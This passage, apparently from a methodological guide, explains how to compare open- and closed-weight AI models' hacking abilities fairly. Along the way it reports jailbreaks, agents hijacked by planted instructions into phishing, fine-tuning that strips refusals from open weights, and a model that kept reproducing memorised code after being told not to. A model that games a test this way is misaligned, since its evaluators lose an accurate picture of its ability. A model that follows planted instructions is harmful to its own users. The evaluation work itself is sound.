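On these requests, removing the outer guardrails made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI chose requests that models tend to refuse, so a typical testbed could give quite different results. Even so, "safeguards off" is too vague for a published comparison. Testers should name the layers they removed and count the refusals that remained.

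GPT-5.6-Cyber is also an imperfect guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol could do without refusals. OpenAI trained it to perform better at some security tasks as well as to refuse less. It scored higher than Sol on one exploit benchmark and lower on a test that included writing reports.

For outside researchers, programmes like Daybreak are often the only way to use a recent closed-weight model with fewer restrictions. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use, limits them to approved purposes and requires legal declarations. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key. Anthropic used a similar approach for Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues credit these defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

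These programmes exist to help defenders, and they suit independent comparisons less well. The developer still chooses who takes part, and they cover only cyber security, which leaves out researchers who study fraud or harassment. A researcher without special access can still measure how much the public version of a closed-weight model helps an attacker, and take an estimate of the model's ability from a government institute that ran the same benchmark.

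### Comparing the safeguards themselves

What an attacker gets from a model depends on how hard the attacker tries to get past its safeguards. A tester who only makes plain requests will only find out how the model responds to someone who makes little effort. Repeating the test with well-known jailbreaks and reporting both results is more informative.

CAISI gave models an equal trial in its 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The American group included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the evaluation compared countries more than it compared open and closed weights. The comparison also measured whether models would respond, which is only the first step towards a successful attack.

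CAISI also reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. This is a serious weakness, but it harms the person using the agent. It doesn't make the model more useful to a criminal who runs it, so it shouldn't count towards the marginal risk from misuse. The US government presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance in AI, which is another reason to look at the individual measurements as well as the headline.

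The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in the closed-weight models Grok 4.5 (xAI) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google). The developers can fix these, so a test of a closed-weight model's safeguards needs a date. A month later, the safeguards may be stronger or weaker than when they were tested.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, found no clear split between open and closed models in a broader safety test of 12 agents across 1,072 simulated work scenarios. In one scenario, an agent reviewing the records for a building permit finds that a fire inspection is still outstanding. A simulated user, played by another language model, presses it to approve the permit anyway. A model judge then reads the whole episode and decides whether the agent behaved safely.

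On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes. Two Claude models did so in less than 10%, and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B did so in more than 80%. But two closed-weight models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Doubao-Seed-1.6, exceeded 70%, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 had a lower rate than every model outside the Claude family. Age may explain part of the gap between the two open-weight models, since Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024 and GLM-5.1 from 2026. The study did not try to separate the effects of age and openness.

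Jia and colleagues measured whether agents with legitimate jobs break rules under pressure, not whether they help criminals. An agent can also fail their test because it misunderstood the records. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that every open-weight model is badly behaved, but it provides little evidence about how useful a model would be to an attacker who removes its refusals.

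Jia and colleagues ran every scenario twice, once telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently and once warning it that actions outside its normal role were strictly prohibited. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, but by different amounts. If testers give two models different system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a session), the prompts alone could make one model look safer than the other.

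### One scaffold or the best for each model

The choice of scaffold can change models' scores and also the gap between them. Pedhapati and colleagues, who work for the security company Hacktron, tested two closed-weight models with Hacktron's system as a common scaffold and also in the developers' own scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code. The scores give more weight to serious flaws.

| Model | Hacktron's scaffold | Developer's own scaffold |
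|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5's lead | 43 points | 6 points |

Hacktron's scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score by about 40 points over Codex but barely raised Opus 4.8's. Either column alone would therefore give a misleading idea of how far apart the models are. Comparing scores across columns would be even more misleading. In Hacktron's scaffold, GLM-5.2 scored 60%, which is 29 points below GPT-5.5 there but 11 points above GPT-5.5 in Codex. Hacktron was testing its own product on one small application, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

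Other companies have found similar effects. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1 in its own security system on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and solved 84.0% of 1,506 tasks on the first attempt. Z.AI had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code. The security company Semgrep tested how well systems detect a common flaw in access controls. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two configurations of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that Semgrep's own system scored between 53% and 61%. GLM-5.2's two-point lead over the better Claude Code configuration is smaller than the nine-point gap between the two configurations, so it is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is the better model for this task.

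If testers can afford only one approach, a common scaffold is better for explaining a difference between models, and the best scaffold for each model is better for estimating harm. If they can afford both, they can check whether the models rank in the same order with both. Testers should confirm that every model can use a common scaffold's tools without formatting errors.

Searching for the best scaffold can bias the comparison. If testers try ten scaffolds on their favourite model and one on another, the favourite gets ten chances at a lucky score. They can avoid this by spending the same number of hours on each model, choosing its scaffold on practice tasks, and then running the real tasks once. Skilled staff may still get more from a model they know well, so it helps if the people who tune each model have similar experience with it.

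### Equal tokens, money or time

An equal token budget may not give each model an equal trial, because models use tokens at different rates. Willison cites figures from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, showing that GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 tokens per task on a general test, while the open-weight MiniMax-M3 wrote 24,000. A tight limit would stop GLM-5.2 earlier in its work. But a model that uses more tokens than others on one kind of task may not do so on another. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model.

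Token prices also differ widely between models. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19. The $85 that the same run costs with Claude Opus 4.5 would buy about 7.1 billion tokens from V4-Pro, or 185 million from GLM-5.2. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with little money might reasonably prefer a weaker model that can make dozens of attempts for the same money.

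Cheap attempts matter most when a model succeeds only occasionally. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, while the best closed-weight models managed 6 or 7. If K3's true chance is 10% per run and the runs are independent, nine runs give it a 61% chance of at least one success, about the same as one run of a model with a 60% success rate. One success in ten is a very rough basis for that calculation, and a real company might notice the first few failures. Still, the calculation shows why testers should give every model the same number of attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Claude Opus 4.6 and two other closed-weight models but found it less reliable. Counting only the best of many attempts would hide that difference.

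A time limit can penalise a model for slow servers, but it makes sense when the attacker has a deadline. The five criminals from the earlier example have $100,000 and a week. At these prices, they could afford more than 1,000 runs of Opus 4.5 or more than 2,000 of GLM-5.2, so money would barely limit them. They would be limited by the week and the risk of getting caught, so a comparison that models attackers like them should probably give each model the same amount of time.

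Most testers should set generous limits on tokens, cost and time, and record each model's progress at regular intervals. They can then compare the models at equal levels of any of these without rerunning anything, as long as no limit cut the runs short.

### Did the token limit undersell Kimi K3?

On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones within 100 million tokens, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Some users of these models think the limit made K3 look weaker than it is. They argue that K3 uses unusually many tokens and probably hit the limit while still making progress. They also say the institutes counted text each time the agent reread it, so 100 million tokens is a much smaller budget than it sounds.

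The counting rule can matter a great deal. An agent normally rereads its whole record before each new step. Suppose that each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and nothing ever shortens it. The agent reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, and after *n* steps the total is:

**Tokens counted = 2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2**

This reaches 100 million after about 315 steps, although the record contains only about 630,000 tokens. A model that adds 4,000 tokens per step would get about 223 steps. Hosts usually charge much less for text they have recently processed, so a budget that counts rereading in full can also be a poor guide to cost.

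The criticism is plausible. K3 completed the whole attack once, so it can do every step, and AISI had already seen other models still progressing at the same limit. But the best closed-weight models worked under that limit too, and some of them would presumably also have gone further with more tokens. The range's limit also cannot explain K3's results on ExploitBench, where it never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. ExploitBench has its own budget, normally 300 turns, which can also affect a comparison. OpenAI found that doubling it to 600 narrowed the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which tends to reason at greater length. The range's limit may well have exaggerated K3's deficit, but it probably did not create it. Running K3 and one of the leading models to 300 million tokens would show much more clearly how much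 the limit matters.

NIST calls the K3 results preliminary, and the institutes did not claim to have found the model's maximum capability. NIST says the way Moonshot AI hosted K3 restricted the institutes to a selective set of tests. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than the estimates for other models.

UK AISI acknowledges a similar limitation in its July comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed-weight models. It made no special effort to elicit the models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. On narrow tasks, it gave each model five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed-weight ones. This suggests that the smaller budget didn't distort the comparison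 on narrow tasks, but it doesn't show what a larger budget would do on a range.

### Reasoning effort

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before they act. More reasoning often helps, but it uses tokens and time, so a model on its highest setting may complete fewer steps within a fixed budget. The names of the settings are not comparable between companies, so one developer's "high" may involve more reasoning than another's "max". Developers may also choose a default setting that favours low cost over performance.

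OpenAI ran each of its models at the highest reasoning level available to the public. This simple way to measure ability works well if the budget is large. With a small budget, testers should try several levels on practice tasks and use the best one for each model. They should still report costs, which vary widely. On one general index, with both models at maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 per task and GLM-5.3 cost $0.68, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

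### Hosting and compression

A closed-weight model is usually hosted by its developer or an approved partner, while many companies can host an open-weight model and may run it differently. Some compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 250 at 4 bits. Light compression may have little effect, but heavy compression can make a model less accurate, and small errors can build up over a long attack.

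Hosts can also shorten the context window, add their own filters or handle tool calls incorrectly. GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens of context, five times as much as GLM-5.1, but a host that allows only 200,000 would remove that advantage. Scores from such a host would understate what an attacker could do with the original weights.

The cleanest solution is for testers to run the published weights themselves at full precision. This requires expensive hardware for the largest models, and it is impossible before the weights are public. K3's weights were not yet public when the institutes assessed it. If testers must use an outside host, they should name it, find out how it compresses the model, and run a sample of tasks on a second host. UK AISI did not use the developers' own services for its open-weight models, and it warns that real costs may therefore differ from its estimates.

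The right version to test also depends on the attacker. A well-funded group could run the full model, while a lone hacker with a single graphics card could at best run a small or heavily compressed one. To study the lone hacker, testers should use a version that fits on that card.

### Reproducing a published score

Before comparing models, testers can check their setup by trying to reproduce a score that each developer has published, using the same benchmark, scaffold and settings. For example, anyone running GLM-5.1 in Claude Code can aim for the 68.7% that Z.AI reports on CyberGym. Chance alone should move a score on the benchmark's 1,506 tasks by only about two points either way. A team that gets 55% probably has a fault in its setup, such as a bad host or broken tool calls, and should look for it before concluding that the model is weak.

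Testers should look for and fix faults with every model in the comparison. If they do so only when a score looks surprisingly low, they will tend to confirm what they already believed. When testers can't reproduce a published score, the reason may also be that the developer ran many attempts and published the best, or left out an important detail. Emailing the developer may settle the question.

A successful reproduction shows that the setup works, but the developer's broader claims could still be too generous. Z.AI described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering test, which was not in the models' training data. Comparing results from independent teams is another useful check. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI reached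 the same conclusion on its narrow tasks, and Irregular's comparison also put the two models in a similar range. A serious fault in any one team's setup would probably have made its result differ from the others.

### Testing open-weight models as attackers could change them

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen its safety controls. People who download the weights can still change the model's refusals. Anthropic's researchers made a version of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals, and Kumari reports that it could still do most of its normal tasks. Testing only the released model would not cover that version.

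Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with more harmful requests, and further training may also make it more capable. This is why OpenAI both removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it in dangerous domains. The two effects need to be measured separately, by testing the modified model on harmful tasks and on equally difficult harmless ones. Improvement on only the harmful tasks probably comes from greater compliance, while improvement on both probably means the model has become more capable.

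Modifying a model badly can also remove its refusals but leave it worse at planning or using tools, so its low score might understate the risk. Testers can detect this by running the original and modified versions on the same harmless tasks. If the modified version does much worse, they should improve the modification before drawing conclusions.

How much effort testers should put into modifying a model depends on the attacker in the risk question. They could set a budget of money, time and expertise for the modification, as they do for the attack itself. The baseline needs the same budget, and so do closed-weight models that customers can fine-tune, although the developers of those models can inspect the training data and refuse the job.

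Modified weights are more dangerous than an ordinary test result. Researchers should store them as securely as the most sensitive tasks and delete them when the study ends. They can publish the scores, the budget and a general description of the change without releasing the weights or the training data.

### Settings to report

Readers need to know the following for every model in a comparison, including the baseline.

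| Setting | What to report | How it can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Which layers were on or off, and the date of the test | Compares one model's ability with another's willingness |
| Refusals | The number and how the scorer treated them, with scores both including and excluding refused tasks | Makes a capable model look weak |
| Jailbreaks | The general type and the effort spent on each model | Makes safeguards look stronger on the model that testers tried less hard to break |
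| System prompt | The full text, or a description if it is sensitive | Changes how readily a model acts |
| Scaffold | Its name and version, and the hours spent adapting it to each model | Credits the model with the software's strengths |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, money and time, how much each run used, and whether rereading counts | Stops some models while they are still making progress |
| Attempts | The number per task and the rule for combining them | Hides differences in reliability |
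| Reasoning effort | The level chosen and why | Leaves one model on a cheap default |
| Hosting | The provider, the precision of the weights and the context limit | Blames the model for the host's faults |
| Modification | The purpose, budget and effect on harmless tasks | Understates what an attacker could do with open weights |
| Reproduced score | The published figure and the testers' own | Leaves a broken setup undetected |

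## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

After the runs, testers calculate the gap between the models. The same logs can make it look large or small, depending on which measure the testers use.

| Measure | Question it answers | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | How often does the agent finish the attack? | To estimate harm, because the marginal-risk formula needs the difference between two success rates |
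| Average steps or milestones | How far does the agent get? | To compare models that rarely or never finish |
| Pooled score | How capable is the model across many tests? | To track models over time, or to compare models that took different tests |
| Capability lag | How long ago did a closed-weight model do as well? | To plan how much time defenders have |
| Cost per success | What does a completed attack cost? | To study attackers with little money or many targets |

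### Success rates from ten runs

In the assessment NIST published in July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, and the best closed-weight models completed it in 6 and 7. Ten runs are too few to establish any of these models' success rates precisely.

A confidence interval shows how imprecise these success rates are. K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to about 45%. The lower end is the success rate at which ten runs would have a 2.5% chance of producing at least one success, and the upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of producing at most one. This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method, and anyone can apply it to the counts that NIST published.

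| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |

Fisher's exact test directly measures how easily equally good models could produce a gap as large as 1 success against 6. The overlap between the two models' intervals doesn't show this. K3 and the model with 6 successes had 7 successes between them in 20 runs. If the models were equally good, those successes would be equally likely to fall on any of the 20 runs, and K3 would get at most one of them only 2.9% of the time. Doubling this to allow for a gap in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For K3 against the model with 7 successes, the p-value is about 0.02.

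For a decision about harm, the size of the gap matters more than whether it is statistically significant. Newcombe's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for the difference between two rates, gives a gap of 8 to 75 percentage points against the model with 6 successes and 17 to 81 points against the one with 7. The first interval excludes zero even though Fisher's test narrowly misses significance, because the two methods calculate uncertainty differently and tend to disagree on borderline results. K3 is therefore probably less reliable than the best closed models, but its gap with the model that had 6 successes could be anywhere from 8 to 75 successes per 100 attempts.

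Testers would need about 17 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 60%. A full run of Claude Opus 4.5 costs about $85, so seven more runs would cost about $600 per model, which seems worth paying.

Choosing the comparison model after seeing the results also introduces bias. According to NIST, four publicly released closed-weight models have solved the range, and the most reliable ones scored 6 and 7. If four equally good models each have ten runs, the luckiest will look better than it is. Testers can avoid this by naming the comparison model beforehand or by giving the top scorer a fresh set of runs.

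### When a model never succeeds

K3 built no full exploit in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, but it might still be able to build one. The exact interval for its success rate runs from 0% to about 9%. With no successes, dividing 3.7 by the number of tries gives a quick estimate of the upper limit.

If the true rate were only 5%, an attacker who tried K3 on 20 independent flaws would still have a 64% chance of at least one full exploit. The 9% limit also applies only to flaws like those tested, which are all in the same browser engine.

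When older models score zero, a new model can look more clearly ahead than it is. Kumari reports that on an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks, while the older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. If two models had the same success rate and four successes between them, one of them would get all four about 12% of the time. This benchmark is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better than GLM-5.2, though it probably is, given its other results.

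### Repeated attempts and different tasks

Repeated attempts at the same flaw can provide less information than the same number of independent attempts. In Anthropic's ExploitBench comparison, GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 5 points either way. But the benchmark has only 41 flaws, so each model presumably made ten attempts at each one, and a model's attempts at the same flaw will tend to have the same result.

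In the extreme case, all ten attempts at a flaw would have the same result, so the test would contain only 41 independent observations per model and the margin would be about 15 points. The true margin is between 5 and 15 points. Testers can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random sets of 41 flaws from the original 41, with repeats, and recalculating the gap for each set. They should keep all the attempts at a flaw together and use the same flaws for both models. Using the same flaws removes some noise from the gap, because a set that happens to contain many easy flaws raises both scores.

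The counting rule can change a result more than the margin of error does. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 attempts, or 14%. Anthropic reports that in another set of ExploitBench runs, the same model achieved a full exploit on 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%, where a flaw counted if the model succeeded either with or without automatic reminders. Both figures are legitimate, but comparing one model's 14% with another's 51% would show a large gap that might not exist.

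GLM-5.3's reported score on CyScenarioBench, a set of multistage attacks from Irregular, can't be compared directly with the Claude models' scores, because it counts scenarios completed at least once, while theirs are success rates for a single attempt. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios (23%). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 16.6% and Mythos Preview at 29.2%. If GLM-5.3 had completed each of its three scenarios in one attempt out of five, its rate for a single attempt would be under 5%, which is below both Claude models instead of between them.

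An interval doesn't account for errors in the test itself. In a different Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. A review of transcripts found that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular then explicitly prohibited the model from reproducing remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the score a better measure of the ability to find flaws in unfamiliar code.

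Changing the setup can also shift a score by more than its stated margin of error. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the model scored 24.4% in the K3 assessment, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. The three-point difference is small next to K3's gap with the best models, but it would matter in a close comparison.

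### What steps and milestones add

Measuring partial progress helps most when few runs succeed. GLM-5.2 has never completed The Last Ones in the institutes' tests, so if we count only complete attacks, K3 leads by one success to none in ten runs, which is no evidence of a difference. But K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. On ExploitBench, neither model achieved a full exploit, but K3 scored 32.2% across the milestones and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The benchmark has 16 milestones for each of 41 flaws, or 656 in total, so K3 reached about 211 and GLM-5.2 about 160.

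The average number of steps also indicates where the failed runs stopped. K3's ten runs reached 170 steps in total, including 32 in the one successful run, so the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. If that figure covers the two models with 6 and 7 successes, their seven failed runs stopped at about step 22 on average. K3 thus finished less often and also tended to fail earlier. The stopping point is useful to know because one lucky run can easily change a count of successes.

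Step averages also need intervals, which depend on how much the runs vary. If individual runs had a standard deviation of 8 steps, the margin of error on a gap between two models with ten runs each would be about 7 steps. K3's deficit of 11.5 steps against the best models would then be clearly larger than chance variation, but its lead of 6 steps over GLM-5.2 would not. If testers publish each run's final step, readers can calculate the margin from the actual variation.

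A model's average should not go into the harm formula as if it were a success rate, because reaching step 16 of 32 does not do half the harm of a completed theft. Some steps give a criminal something valuable, such as a set of passwords, while others give nothing until the next step succeeds. Testers can account for this by naming the steps at which real harm begins and reporting how often each model reaches them.

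### How a pooled score works

A model can score close to the frontier on one test and far below it on another. CAISI (2025) found that the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 15 points below GPT-5 on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, and about 33 points below it on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Pooling puts many tests on a single scale, even if some models have no scores on some of them.

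In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To place it among 35 models, CAISI used item response theory, which assumes that the chance of a model solving a task is

**p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed successes and failures at once. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally.

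CAISI then converted the abilities to its usual scale, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The ratio of two models' odds is 10 raised to the power of their gap in points divided by 400.

| Model | Score, with 95% interval | Odds compared with DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times |
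| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 800 ± 28 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 times |

GPT-5.5 leads V4-Pro by 460 points, which means its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro has a 20% chance of solving some task, its odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 3.5, which is a 78% chance.

The same lead means something different on easier or harder tasks.

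| V4-Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's predicted chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| 20% | 78% | 58 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

To estimate harm from a pooled score, an analyst therefore first needs to know how hard the attack is, and then has to convert the score back into success rates.

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 is 460 ± 40 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds. V4-Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is 51 ± 54 points, so the two could be equal. These ranges are approximate because CAISI estimated all the scores from overlapping sets of tasks, so the errors are not fully independent.

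### Objections to CAISI's method

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks it reported, V4-Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's choice of tests is easier to defend, because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. However, outsiders cannot check the private tests. CAISI built one of them itself, and it also built the only cyber benchmark in its main table.

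The formula also assumes that ability is a single quantity, so that one model's advantage over another is the same on every task once difficulty is taken into account. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking and V4-Pro do not fit this assumption well. GPT-5's odds of success were about 1.9 times Kimi K2 Thinking's on CVE-Bench and 4.2 times on Cybench. On CAISI's cyber benchmark, V4-Pro solved 32% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71%, which is about 5 times the odds rather than 14. Some of that difference arises because averaging easy and hard tasks together shrinks the ratio. The rest may reflect real differences between cyber tasks and the other domains. In addition, CAISI ran only a subset of that benchmark on V4-Pro and used the statistical model to estimate the full score, so the cyber result is not a fully independent test of the formula.

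A single score also doesn't show which tasks each model can do. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, compared V4-Pro with the open-weight GLM-5.1 on ten hacking scenarios. V4-Pro was weaker on its own, but it approached the scenarios differently, so attackers could do more with both models than with GLM-5.1 alone. For example, if an existing model solves tasks 1 to 6 and a new, weaker model solves tasks 5 to 8, the new model adds two tasks that no available model could do before. A tester who compared only their pooled scores would conclude that it adds nothing. Testers can check for this by counting the tasks that only the new model solves, but they should also give the older model extra attempts, because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck.

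Pooling is still reasonable despite these objections, but they are a good reason to publish each domain's results next to the pooled score, as CAISI does. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also calculated a separate cyber score, which is more relevant to misuse.

### How test ceilings hide gaps

On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. The models would seem almost equal from these tests alone.

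The same thing happened with cyber tests in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks, and sceptics argued from this that Mythos Preview was no better. Epoch AI found that some of the benchmarks were close to their ceilings, and that some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Newer and harder tests showed a clearer difference. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. But GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on CAISI's hacking puzzles, with 70.5% against 65.6%, so Mythos Preview's lead depended on the skill being tested as well as on how close the benchmark was to its ceiling.

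The highest achievable score can be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Suppose one model scores 57% and another 62%. On the raw scores, the better model seems to have only 1.2 times the odds of success. Dividing both scores by 65% raises them to 88% and 95%, which gives the better model 2.9 times the odds.

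If the real ceiling were 70%, the ratio would be 1.8, so a small error in the ceiling can change the ratio a lot when scores are close to it. Epoch AI reported that its results did not depend much on the choice of ceiling. Testers should still try several plausible ceilings and look for harder tasks if the answer changes.

### Measuring capability lag

Capability lag expresses a gap in scores as a length of time. UK AISI took each open-weight model's average success rate on its 70 narrow tasks, found the closed-weight model with a similar rate and counted the months between the two releases. It made the same comparison using the number of steps completed on The Last Ones.

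| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | The Last Ones | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

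UK AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This summary does not cover V4-Pro's result on the cyber range. V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was already behind the cyber frontier when it came out. The estimate is therefore fair for GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, but understates V4-Pro's lag.

Equal scores are also less exact than they look in the table. With 350 attempts per model (five per task), a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points if the attempts are independent, and about 12 points if all five attempts at a task always give the same result. Several closed models could fall within that margin. A tiny change in score can also change the estimated lag by months. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the narrow tasks, its nearest match might have been Opus 4.5 instead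 of Opus 4.6, and its lag would have grown from 4 months to nearly 7. Fitting a line through the frontier models' scores avoids such jumps, but it assumes steady progress.

### Why DeepSeek V4-Pro is both 5 and 8 months behind

CAISI's estimate of an 8-month lag is for general ability, and cyber security counts for only a fifth of the score. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and to one from December 2025 overall, a difference of about two months.

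For V4-Pro, the difference between the two institutes' results seems more likely to come from what their cyber tests measure than from the choice of domains. Cyber security was one of V4-Pro's weaker areas in CAISI's evaluation, where it solved the same share of puzzles as the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so a lag based on that test alone would probably not have been shorter than 8 months. CAISI used 285 difficult puzzles, whereas 43 of UK AISI's 70 tasks are at the two easier levels, where newer models can't get much further ahead of older ones. This ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the whole difference, however, because UK AISI found the same matches with its full set of 96 tasks and a larger budget.

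The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark reads UK AISI's chart as putting V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Matching it with Opus 4.5 gives a lag of 5 months, and matching it with GPT-5, as CAISI did, gives 8 months. A careful summary is that V4-Pro was 5 to 8 months behind on narrow tasks and further behind on long attacks.

GLM-5.3's lag also varies with the test. Barry puts the model 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's pooled cyber index. In Anthropic's test, it nearly matched Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits, and Mythos Preview came out between 4 and 5 months earlier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so the lag would be shorter if measured from the first comparable model that the public could use.

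The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. If the closed frontier stood at V4-Pro's 800 points in August 2025 and at GPT-5.5's 1260 in April 2026, it rose by 460 points in eight months. Opus 4.6 had scored 999 in February, so more than half of that rise came in the last two months. An open-weight model that stayed eight months behind would have fallen much further behind in ability during that time. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

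Published lag estimates rarely include uncertainty intervals, although these can be very wide. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Showing that a lag has shrunk from 8 months to 6 would require much more precise estimates.

### Cost per success

A simple estimate of the cost of one completed attack is

**Cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate**

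Suppose one model costs $85 per run and succeeds 60% of the time, while another costs $46 and succeeds 10% of the time. The first costs about $142 per success and the second costs $460, more than three times as much, despite being cheaper per run. If the 10% comes from a single success in ten runs, the success rate is so uncertain that the second model's cost per success could be anywhere from about $100 to $18,000.

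UK AISI avoided this problem by comparing costs only on tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. This compares efficiency fairly on easy tasks, but it leaves out harder ones, where a cheap model may fail many times before it succeeds.

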